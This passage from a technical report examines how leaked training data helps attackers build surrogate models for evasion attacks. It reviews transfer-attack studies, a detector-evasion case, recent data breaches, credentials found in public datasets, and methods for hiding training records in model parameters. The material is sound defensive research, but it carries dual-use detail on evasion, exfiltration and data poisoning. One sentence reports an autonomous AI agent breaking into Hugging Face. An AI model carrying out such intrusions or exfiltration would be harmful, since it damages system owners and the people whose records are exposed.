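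The training data still matters in this account, because correlations in the data constrain how a model arranges its patterns. An attacker with the leaked data would have those correlations, but a surrogate trained on them might not arrange its patterns the same way as the deployed model. This is another reason for an attacker to train several surrogates.

### Robust surrogates make stronger attacks

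An attacker who holds the data can also choose how to train a surrogate on it. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (December 2025) reported in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarial training, the main defence against evasion, makes a model a better surrogate. They adversarially trained 36 image models and obtained an ordinary version of each. For the main comparison, they used 2,000 ImageNet pictures to make attacks on eight small surrogates, half of them adversarially trained, and tried those attacks on 16 larger targets. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

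| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The choice of surrogate made a difference of 35 percentage points against robust targets and about 6 against ordinary ones. The two columns are harder to compare because the robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on features that many models share. When they mapped which pixels influenced two versions of one model, the robust version depended on an ostrich's head, body and legs, and the ordinary one on feather texture and background. If they are right, an attack on the bird's shape would affect more models than an attack on its texture. The explanation is reasonable, but the maps don't prove it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that many brittle patterns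 are entangled with meaningful ones, and that attackers can use this connection to make attacks that transfer. The result also fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks made on smoother surrogates transfer better, since adversarial training tends to smooth a model.

The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 of its 255 steps, eight times the limit used in training the robust models, and the main comparison used only one attack method. The result may not hold for smaller changes or outside image recognition. The surrogates and targets were also all trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't measure how much access to the training data helps an attacker. Still, a team testing the effect of a leak should include robust surrogates, or it may underestimate the attacker.

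### What else the data reveals

A dataset is useful to an attacker even before they train anything on it.

| What the attacker can read | How it could help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The classes and their sizes | Finding objects the model has no name for, and which answer it favours when unsure | Follows from the data, but the effect on attacks is untested in the work above |
| Rare or missing cases | Choosing conditions in which the model has had little practice | Sadler's judgement, and the scanner's empty gap |
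| Labelling errors | Copying malicious examples that the developers marked harmless | Indirect |
| Misleading cues | Changing a detail that the model relies on and people ignore | Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues |
| The spread of normal records | Designing poison that resembles them | Experiments show that poison transfers, but not that it stays hidden |

Suppose the vehicle recogniser's training data contains no images of snow and no class for decoys. An enemy who knew this would try winter camouflage and decoys first. That could save a lot of effort, but the recogniser might still handle both correctly, so the enemy would have to test them on a surrogate model to find out.

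Labelling rules can be as revealing as the labels. In the Android dataset that Demontis and colleagues used, an app counts as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flag it. All other apps count as legitimate, including any malware that only four scanners flagged. An attacker who knew the rule could look for such malware and imitate it.

Whether imitation works depends on the learning algorithm. If the file scanner's developers had mislabelled the malicious file at (5,5) as harmless, the boundary would have moved only to x + y = 7.87, and the scanner would still catch a copy of that file. A scanner that instead gave each new file the label of the most similar training file would let the copy through.

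Some learning algorithms copy values from the training data into the model. A decision tree sorts inputs by comparing their features with thresholds, and in Demontis and colleagues' tests those thresholds came from values in the training set. One tree distinguished an eight from a nine by whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 and changed the answer. An attacker who has the training data can list the possible thresholds without seeing the tree.

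The data can also help an attacker get poison past a filter at the next retraining. Suppose the scanner's developers reject any new harmless file more than 1.5 from the average of the trusted ones. An attacker with the leaked files knows that this average is (1.5,1.5) and can submit a file at (2.5,2.5), which is 1.41 away and passes. An attacker with the gathered files would measure from their average, (2.5,1.5), and might submit a file at (3.5,2.5), which is also 1.41 away. But that file is 2.24 from the real average, so the filter rejects it.

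Demontis and colleagues made poisoned data against surrogate models and found that it also damaged other models, especially when the surrogate was about as complex as the target. They didn't test whether a filter would have caught the poisoned data.

### A test on a traffic detector

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used a surrogate to attack a detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages that malware exchanges with its operators. *added palo alto case-studies* (keithmanville, 2020), a contribution to MITRE's case collection, records the test. The company's researchers took the surrogate's design from a published paper and trained it on about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious headers from web traffic, a dataset similar to the one used to train the company's production model. The surrogate caught about 99% of malicious headers, raised false alarms on about 0.01%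 of harmless ones, and performed much like the production model.

The researchers then removed header fields that command-and-control traffic doesn't normally need, such as the one that controls caching. The malware could still communicate without them. The researchers repeatedly queried the model and adjusted the headers until it classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence. Before the changes, it had classified a known malicious header as malicious with more than 99% confidence.

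In Demontis and colleagues' terms, the researchers had a close substitute for D and took f from public research. A later version of the record, copied in PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, describes the trained model as a proxy for the target and lists the evasion as a separate step. This suggests that the altered headers also fooled the production detector, but neither version states this clearly.

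The case is good evidence that similar data and a public design are enough to build a realistic surrogate, but weaker evidence about how leaked data helps attackers. The researchers worked for the company they were attacking, so they knew what similar data would look like, and they also relied on queries. The record does not include a success rate or a comparison with a surrogate trained on other data.

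Attackers can sometimes build a surrogate model from queries alone, without the training data. PromptRiskDB describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public interfaces of commercial translation systems to build a copy of them. Adversarial inputs developed on the copy then caused wrong words, vulgar output and missing sentences on the Google Translate and Systran websites. Keeping training data secret may therefore not protect a system from surrogate attacks if anyone can query it.

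## Testing how much a leaked dataset would give an attacker

Even without a leak, an attacker can usually find some data to train a surrogate on. The value of a leak is therefore the difference between two attacks:

leak premium = success with the leaked training set − success with the best data the attacker could get otherwise.

Success here means the share of altered inputs that fool the real model. If an enemy can fool the vehicle recogniser 70% of the time using stolen images, but only 40% of the time using its own photographs, the leak raises the enemy's success rate by 30 percentage points. Published experiments have measured parts of this difference, but most also change something besides the data.

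### Data from a different source

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, describe trying to test commercial models without knowing what data to train a surrogate on. They built a controlled version of the problem with three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 images through Bing and 10,000 through Google. They trained models on each source with four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, and three architectures, which made 72 models. Every model served as a surrogate against every model for the same task. With seven calculated attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring, this came to 12,960 tests.

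Differences in source, class balance and architecture each reduced the attacker's success somewhat, and architecture mattered most. The calculated attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if their images came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, many attacks barely worked. An attacker who had the leaked data but used a different architecture from the target's could therefore do badly.

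The study's main comparison of image sources can't show how much an attacker gains by using the same source as the target. It compares Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with Google-trained surrogates attacking Bing-trained targets, so the attacker has the wrong source in both cases. For cats and dogs, the two directions gave nearly the same results. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models worked better, perhaps because those models were less accurate to begin with.

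The results on class balance are more useful for judging a leak, because a leaked dataset reveals how many examples each class has. In the men-and-women task, when the target had trained on a 20/80 split, attacks that disguised the rarer class worked regardless of the surrogate's class balance, while disguising the more common class was extremely hard. If the same holds for malware, a scanner trained on few malicious files would be easier to trick into labelling malware harmless, and a thief could spot this weakness from the class counts alone.

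Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended the design to adversarially trained targets in *DUMB and DUMBer*. They used ten training strategies, nine meant to add robustness, which gave 240 targets for each task and about 130,000 tests. But they made the calculated attacks only on surrogates without adversarial training, and Awad and colleagues found that attacks made on such surrogates were much weaker against robust targets.

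*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) found the same in a larger test of nine transfer attacks across 181 image models. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points. The defended surrogate's degree of robustness made little difference.

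Much of the research on transfer attacks gives the attacker the target's training data without counting it as knowledge of the target. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found this in most of the earlier attacks they reviewed in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. To test attacks without that data, they downloaded about 2 million images for the ImageNet classes from services such as Flickr and Google, and trained surrogate models on some of them. They compared these with surrogates trained on ImageNet, the targets' own dataset. The table shows how much attacks made with each group of surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy.

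| Surrogates | Downloaded images | ImageNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks | 53.9 points | 57.8 points | 3.9 |
| Four networks, two of them VGG | 57.1 points | 67.5 points | 10.4 |
| Four networks, two of them ResNet | 58.1 points | 71.9 points | 13.8 |

The differences fit the claim that shared data inflates reported transfer, but we can't tell by how much, because the surrogates in the first column covered 24 classes and those in the second covered all 1,000. With three networks and downloaded images, going from 2 classes to 24 had increased the drop in accuracy from 33.6 to 53.9 points. The longer class list could therefore account for much of the gap, and an attacker may be able to get a class list from a product's documentation.

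### The same records or merely similar ones

A leak gives the attacker the exact records the target was trained on, while an attacker who collects data carefully might get similar records from the same source. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared the two cases in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They trained each surrogate and each target on half of a dataset, using the same half for full overlap and different halves for no overlap. They kept the amount of data and the architecture constant. They also varied how many classes the two models had in common, and ran each setting five times.

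| Dataset | Classes in the full dataset | Correlation between shared data and attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that success rose exactly in line with the proportion of shared data. On CIFAR-10, success tended to fall as that proportion grew, so having the target's own records didn't help. More shared data usually meant more success on the two datasets with 100 classes.

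Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. It may arise because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so each model depends more on the particular images it saw. That would fit the analysis by Demontis and colleagues, in which attacks transfer badly from surrogates that vary a lot with their training sample. If this explanation is right, leaks should matter most for systems trained on scarce data.

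The correlations measure how steadily success rose, but not by how much. The results also varied widely between runs when the models shared few classes. To reduce this variation, the researchers designed an attack that averages its changes over random subsets of the surrogate's classes. Success then rose steadily with the proportion of shared data and hardly depended on the number of shared classes. The researchers suggest running this attack with few shared classes and no shared data to estimate the least an attacker could achieve.

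Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, asked what remains uncertain when the attacker has everything except the parameters. Their surrogate and targets had the same training data, architecture and algorithm, and differed only in their random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits and tried every example on 100 targets. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, compared with 36% for photographs from CIFAR-10.

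They then trained a second CIFAR-10 surrogate from different starting weights and made a matching set of examples on it. Matching examples had the same result against a target 80% of the time, but much of that agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Without those, agreement fell to 27%. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will work, and that this should deter anyone who can't risk failing. A fugitive trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for instance, wouldn't accept even a 20% chance of being caught.

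The experiment's success rates are probably lower than a careful thief would achieve, because its method produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, whereas attackers who want transfer push well past it. A thief with the data could also train 100 copies and keep only the inputs that fool most of them. Such inputs were rare in the experiment, but a few of the starting digits produced examples that fooled at least 80% of the targets on average. Exact training data therefore lets an attacker estimate an input's chance of success and choose the inputs most likely to work, though success still isn't certain.

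*TransferBreaker* (2026) comes closer to measuring the advantage a leak gives an attacker. It tests a defence for speech-recognition models that developers have fine-tuned on private recordings. It measures attacks by the word error rate they cause, so a higher rate means a stronger attack. Attacks made on the public base model caused an average error rate of 27.8%. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and trains a surrogate model on public speech, caused 43.1%. When the surrogate was trained on the target's private data and differed from the target only in its random seed, the four reported results ranged from 45.2% to 53.4%.

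If these figures are comparable, the private data added roughly 2 to 10 points. Knowing the defence and training a surrogate on public recordings had already added 15 points. For this system, leaking the defence might therefore do more harm than leaking the private recordings.

### Training data compared with queries

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, sorted published attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knew, and compared their success rates. These are the results for undefended ImageNet models:

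| Attack | What the attacker had | Limit on the change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | Training data and training method | 10/256 for each colour value | 93.5% |
| ATA | Training data and training method | 1,024 pixels, changed freely | 79.7% |
| LGV | Training data and training method | Not stated | 72.4% |
| Pixle | Queries that returned scores | Number of pixels changed | 98.5% |
| MASSA | Queries that returned only labels | Straight-line distance | 99.5% |

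The two query attacks used no training data and still did better than the best transfer attack. This is good evidence that keeping the training data secret won't protect an undefended model that anyone can query freely. The comparison is imprecise because the attacks worked under different limits. The three transfer attacks relied on the same knowledge, yet their results span 21 points, far more than the gap between BIA and the query attacks.

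The success rates also include mistakes that the models would have made anyway. The targets in the BIA tests misclassified about 25% of unaltered images. If all of those stayed wrong, the attack turned about 91% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a score that corrects for this by subtracting the square of the error rate on unaltered images from the square of the success rate. BIA scores 0.9348² − 0.2514², or 0.81, while Pixle scores 0.90 and MASSA 0.92.

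Fenaux and Kerschbaum compare two attacks on CIFAR-10 and take the results as a sign that training data is critical for transfer attacks. AEG, which used the training data, succeeded 92.6% of the time on average against five undefended models. BIA, which used data from a different distribution, succeeded 47.2% of the time. Because the two figures come from different attacks on different targets, the gap may not be due to training data alone. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also call the BIA result unreliable because its target was a custom model.

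AEG allows a narrower comparison. Against the ResNet-18 architecture, it reached 97.3% with the training data and 87.0% with fresh data from the same distribution, which puts the value of the exact records at about 10 points. The true value could be higher, because the attacker with fresh data also knew the exact architecture, which should have helped. However, the source for the 87.0% gave no error rate for unaltered images, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum mark the 87.0% as unreliable too.

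Robust training sharply reduced the attack's success. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AEG succeeded only 21.6% of the time even with the training data, and the model already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images. A leak may therefore help an attacker much less against a robust model, although AEG's surrogates may not have been the best for attacking it.

### How far secrecy helps

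Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into secrecy. Barreno and colleagues doubted in 2006 that hiding training data would achieve much. The success of query attacks and of surrogate models trained on similar data gives their doubt some support. Developers may also have built the target from a public model that attackers can download.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) attacked CLIP, a family of public models that link images with text, using single patterns that each work on many pictures. Patterns prepared with ImageNet pictures succeeded 69.2% of the time on average across eight classification tests, compared with 65.4% for patterns prepared with another public collection. The choice of surrogate models mattered more than the choice of pictures. However, the pictures were used only to prepare the attack, and the experiment didn't change the surrogates' training data.

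Another argument against relying on secrecy is practical. A team may not know that its data has leaked, so a defence that works only while the data stays secret can fail without warning, and the team can't undo the leak once it finds out. By this argument, developers should assume that attackers already have the dataset and test their defences on that basis.

The case for keeping training data secret is strongest where attackers can't query the model. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool it but couldn't send it trial pictures. Medicine has several ways of classifying pain, so the attacker might not know which labels the model uses. Some malware detectors are similar, because companies guard their data and may not show outsiders the model's outputs. In these cases an attacker has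 to build a surrogate and hope that attacks on it also work on the real model. Having the training data would remove much of the guesswork.

Limits on queries can put a public service in a similar position. Fenaux and colleagues argue that rate limits can stop most query attacks and that keeping the parameters secret prevents white-box attacks, so they regard transfer attacks as the most realistic threat. But they add that training data usually comes from public sources, which leaves little of it to keep secret.

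They also calculated how much a developer gains by keeping a defence secret. In their model, the developer deploys either a defended or an undefended classifier, and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. An attacker who knows the developer's choice can use the matching surrogate. If the choice is secret, the developer can sometimes gain by choosing between the two classifiers at random. Secrecy reduced the attacker's success in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but only by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also pick the best attack, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. This is weak support for secrecy in general. It is also little evidence about the value of keeping training data secret, because training data contains far more information than whether a classifier is defended.

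The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they apply to different decisions. When developers design and test a defence, they should assume that the attacker has the training data, since the assumption has little downside and the leak may already have happened. When they decide how much to spend on guarding the data, they need to know how much a thief would gain from it. The gain may be close to nothing for a chatbot trained on web pages but large for the vehicle recogniser. Developers have to measure it for their own system, because they can't work it out from the experiments above.

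### Measuring the leak premium

The test compares surrogate models that differ only in their training data. It is useful to compare at least four versions. The success rates in the table are invented.

| Surrogate's training data | Attacker it represents | Success against the real model |
|---|---|---|
| The full training set | Someone with the whole leak | 62% |
| A random tenth of it | Someone with part of the leak | 48% |
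| Fresh data from the same source | Someone who can collect or buy the same kind of data | 54% |
| Public data | Someone with no special access | 35% |

If outsiders can get only public data, the leak premium is 62 − 35 = 27 points. If they can collect fresh data from the same source, it is 62 − 54 = 8 points, because most of the benefit came from having the right kind of data rather than the exact records. Even a tenth of the dataset, at 48%, would add 13 points for someone who otherwise had only public data. A team could use that result to decide whether splitting the data between several stores would reduce the harm from a single theft.

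The test has six steps:

1. Decide what counts as success and how far an attacker may change an input. Choose about 1,000 inputs that the real model handles correctly and did not train on.
2. Assemble the datasets. Spend real effort on the public one, as an attacker would. To find the value of the exact records, make the fresh dataset as large as the full training set, or cut both to the same size.
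3. Train surrogates on each dataset with at least three architectures and five random seeds. Include adversarially trained versions.
4. Prepare attacks on the surrogates alone, using several methods and the whole permitted change. Also try attacks that fool several surrogates at once.
5. Send the results to the real model, through the same checks and processing that an outsider's input would meet. Use the same starting inputs for every surrogate.
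6. Average the success rates for each dataset and subtract. Report the rates as well as the difference.

If the team can't get fresh data, it can use the design from Richards and colleagues. The team trains a stand-in for the real model on half the dataset, then compares surrogates trained on that half with surrogates trained on the other half. The result applies only roughly to the real model, which was trained on twice as much data.

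Testing small models takes a modest amount of compute. Four datasets, three architectures and five seeds make 60 surrogates. Richards and colleagues needed about 1.25 hours on one graphics processor to train each CIFAR-100 model, so 60 would take about 75 hours. Training the adversarially trained versions and running the attacks would take more time. Few teams could retrain a large language model even once, so teams testing one can start from a public base model and vary only the fine-tuning data, which is also the part most likely to be secret.

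A difference measured on a sample of inputs is uncertain. For success rates p₁ and p₂, measured on separate samples of n₁ and n₂ inputs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

If the leaked-data attack succeeds at a rate of 62% and the public-data attack at 35%, on 1,000 inputs each, the premium is 27 points, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Using the same 1,000 inputs for both attacks usually narrows the margin. Suppose both attacks succeed on 320 inputs, only the leaked-data attack succeeds on 300, only the public-data attack succeeds on 30, and both fail on 350. The rates are still 62% and 35%, but the margin falls to about 3 points.

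These margins account only for the choice of inputs. Results also vary between training runs, and that variation can be larger. Suppose five surrogates trained on the leaked data succeed on 70%, 55%, 66%, 58% and 61% of the inputs, and five trained on public data succeed on 41%, 29%, 38%, 30% and 37%. The averages are again 62% and 35%, but the variation between runs alone gives the 27-point difference a margin of about 8 points. A team that trained only one surrogate of each kind could have found a difference anywhere from 14 points (55 − 41) to 41 points (70 − 29).

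The team should repeat the test with the number of queries a real attacker could make. With no queries, the rates might be 62% with the leaked data and 35% without it. They might be 71% and 55% with 100 queries for each input, and 98% and 97% with 5,000. The premium would fall from 27 points to 16 and then to 1. In that case, limiting queries would help a great deal while the data stayed secret, but less after a leak.

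A small premium can mean that the model is already easy to fool. If attacks succeed 98% of the time with the leaked data and 97% without it, a leak would hardly matter, and money would be better spent on making the model harder to fool than on guarding its data.

The practical importance of the premium also depends on how often the attack has to work. Suppose attempts are independent. An attacker who needs only one success in ten attempts would succeed 98.7% of the time with public data and almost always with the leaked data, so the leak would add about one percentage point. If the attacker instead needed five vehicles in a row to pass unrecognised, the chance would be 0.5% with public data and 9% with the leaked data, about 17 times as high. The person who ranked the threats should say which case applies.

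The team should guard the surrogates and the successful inputs as carefully as the real model. Together they amount to a finished attack.

### Mistakes that distort the result

Tests of how much a leaked dataset helps an attacker can easily vary the wrong thing. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested attacks on five detectors of faked video. The strongest method succeeded 99.6% of the time when the surrogate and target were the same detector, and 89.8% when they were different detectors trained on the same dataset. In the tests labelled "cross-dataset", it succeeded about 65% to 67% of the time. They conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data distribution to do serious damage.

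But their surrogates and targets had all trained on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. For the cross-dataset tests, the researchers changed the videos under attack but kept the same surrogates. The lower figures therefore measure how well the attacks work on unfamiliar videos, not how well an attacker would do without the training data. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train surrogates on a different dataset and attack the original videos.

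Another common error is to count inputs the model already gets wrong as successful attacks. If the model misclassifies 25% of the test inputs before the attack, and they stay wrong, both attacks are credited with those errors. A true gap of 27 points between their success rates would then appear as about 20. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids the problem by using 500 inputs that every surrogate and target handled correctly before the attack. For a leak test, it is better to require this only of the real model, because a surrogate trained on public data will make more mistakes, and leaving those inputs out could make the attacker without a leak look better than they are.

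Several other choices can push the result up or down:

| Mistake | Effect on the measured premium |
|---|---|
| Changing the architecture, the class list or the amount of data along with its source | Too high or too low, since the leak gets credit or blame for the other changes |
| Giving the attacker without a leak a small or careless dataset | Too high |
| Reporting the best run with leaked data and the average run with public data | Too high |
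| Using only ordinary surrogates against a robust model | Often too low, because neither attack works well |
| Stopping each attack at the surrogate's boundary | Unpredictable, because small differences between models decide the result |
| Allowing changes so large that even random noise fools the model | Too low, because both rates approach 100% |
| Adjusting the attacks after seeing the real model's answers | Often too low, because the attacker without a leak gets free queries |
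| Attacking the model alone when the product has other checks around it | Too high or too low, depending on which attacks the checks would stop |

A quick control shows whether the permitted changes are so large that random noise works almost as well as an attack. The team adds random noise of the permitted size to the same 1,000 inputs and sends them to the real model. If the noise alone fools the model on 30% of them, a public-data attack that succeeds on 35% adds very little, and the team should repeat the test with a smaller limit on the changes.

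## How training data leaks

A leak's value to an attacker depends partly on how much of the dataset gets out. Thieves who break into a storage system can copy every record exactly, and malicious training code can hide a large share of the records inside the model. An attacker who has only the finished model usually recovers fragments or learns a single fact about the data. Any of these leaks can harm the people the records describe, but few give an attacker enough data to train a good surrogate model.

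### Theft from storage and suppliers

Developers often share training data with companies that label it, store it or run the training. A break-in at one of these companies can therefore expose data from many customers.

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attackers breached Mercor in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. The Next Web dates the release to 27 March, but TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM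 packages* cites an analysis by the security company Datadog that dates it to 24 March.

Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, but what the attackers took is less certain. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Those items add up to about four terabytes, and none is obviously a customer's training set. However, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach also exposed customers' datasets. Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed customer or contractor data.

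Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. In July, the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still described Mercor as having lost its work with Meta because of the breach. If the gang's list is complete, the theft seriously violated contractors' privacy but gave nobody the means to copy a customer's model.

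LiteLLM suffered a separate attack in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project had accidentally published a master key in May, then removed the file containing it without cancelling the key. An attacker used the key to distribute another malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through that version.

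The clearest recent theft of datasets happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. On 9 November, the company reported that the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts.

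Fireworks AI also disclosed a second breach, on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets among the material the hackers reached. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

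Two customers have described what they lost:

- The attacker used a key that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had issued to Fireworks. It opened a store of coding agent traces, which are records of an AI agent's work, that Cursor had permission to use for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users outside its privacy mode.
- Notion, which makes workplace software, at first found only synthetic test data in the files. Four days later, Fireworks warned it that the attackers might also have reached customer data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says this turned out to include chat transcripts, most of which carried no label showing who wrote them.

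A thief who stole a customer's fine-tuning data from a service like Fireworks could build an excellent surrogate by repeating the fine-tuning on the same open model. But it is unclear how many of the stolen datasets were training sets. Cursor's traces were a small sample, and Notion had used its transcripts to classify how customers used AI.

Leaked training data can also lead to an attack on the software supply chain rather than on the model. A few of Cursor's traces contained working credentials, which the attacker used to get into other systems. On 29 October the attacker placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension where up to 5,000 Cursor users may have downloaded it.

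A July break-in at Hugging Face, the main public library of models and datasets, also exposed data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets.

Reports on the Mercor, Fireworks and Hugging Face breaches describe no later evasion attack that used the stolen data. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because transfer attacks leave little trace. But Fireworks linked its early October breach to criminals who sell stolen access to language models, and they had no obvious need for an evasion attack.

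### Working credentials in public datasets

Public datasets can also contain credentials that give access to private ones. Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, about 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reports that the company found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

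Ayrey counted 237 Hugging Face tokens with write permission and 70 with administrative rights over an organisation, and some of them probably allowed a stranger to change training data. On Hugging Face a dataset is a type of repository, and an ordinary write token covers every repository its owner can edit. Anyone who found such a token could therefore poison any datasets the owner maintained. Ayrey doesn't say how many of the owners maintained datasets, and reports no case of tampering.

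Other credentials included 8,594 working database logins and Amazon keys to at least 51.7 terabytes of private files. The researchers checked sizes and permissions without opening the files, so nobody knows how much of this was training data. Many of the databases looked like tutorials or hobby projects.

Deleting a leaked credential from one dataset may not remove it from circulation. In one case, someone pasted an Amazon key into a chatbot. The key ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations, which was copied into other datasets about 18 times.

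### Training code that hides records in the model

Malicious training code can leak data even if the developer keeps it on a computer with no internet connection and releases only the finished model, because the code can hide records in the model's parameters.

The file scanner shows how little room this takes. Its four parameters are 1.5, 1.5, 5.5 and 5.5, and its eight training files have 16 coordinates, each a single digit. Malicious code could add four digits to the end of each parameter:

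| Original parameter | Altered parameter | Hidden files |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.50001121 | (1,1), (2,1) |
| 1.5 | 1.50001222 | (1,2), (2,2) |
| 5.5 | 5.50005565 | (5,5), (6,5) |
| 5.5 | 5.50005666 | (5,6), (6,6) |

The boundary moves from x + y = 7 to about x + y = 7.00007, so no accuracy test would reveal the change. But anyone who knows the code can recover all eight files.

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, demonstrated this on real models. One of their methods overwrites the least significant bits of each parameter, much as the table does with decimal digits. Another adds a term to the training loss:

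L(θ; D) − λ · |corr(θ, s)|.

Here s is the secret data written as a list of numbers, corr measures how closely the parameters follow that list, and λ sets how much corr counts in the loss. Minimising the loss pushes the parameters towards a pattern that encodes the secret. To someone reading the code, the extra term can look like regularisation, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its training set too closely. By encoding data in the parameters, the researchers made a text classifier leak 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

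Researchers found a way to get training records out of a model that an attacker can only query. Malicious code adds artificial inputs to the training set, with labels that encode the records. A model with two classes gives one bit per query, so a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, stored at four bits per pixel, would take 4,096 queries. The researchers accurately reconstructed 17 complete training images from a classifier that labelled faces as male or female.

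Data in the lowest bits is easy to destroy. Rounding the scanner's parameters to two decimal places would erase all eight files, and developers often round parameters to make a model smaller and faster. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, July 2026) describes a more durable method called GradLock. It uses a fixed rule to choose parameters, writes training images into them before training starts, and blocks every later update to them. Training adjusts the other parameters to work around the locked ones. The attacker later applies the same rule to the released model and reads out the images.

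Kim and colleagues recovered nearly perfect copies of digits, photographs and celebrity faces in under a second. The hidden images survived rounding, pruning (removing less important parameters) and fine-tuning better than those hidden by earlier methods. In a study, 93.3% of developers missed the malicious code, which the researchers had disguised as a convenient utility. But the method assumes that nobody monitors training closely. A developer who compared the parameters before and after training could notice that some had not changed.

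Training code can leak anywhere from a few images to most of a dataset. Seven thousand of 10,000 documents would probably be enough to train a good surrogate, since surrogates in Demontis and colleagues' experiments did about as well with a fifth of the data. But an attacker who reads records hidden in the model's parameters already has the model and can attack it directly, so the records mainly add a privacy breach. They matter more for evasion if the developers later deploy a different, private model trained on the same data.

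### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on than on similar ones they have never seen. A strong version of the attack uses this difference as follows:

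1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's and trains many models on it, half with the record in question and half without.
2. They measure each model's loss on the record.
3. They query the target with the record and calculate its loss from the answer.
4. They work out which group of models the target's loss fits better.

Suppose the loss on a record averages 0.2 in models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.8 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that the target model's loss on the record is 0.3. If both groups' losses follow bell curves, a loss of 0.3 is about seven times as likely for a model trained with the record as for one trained without it.

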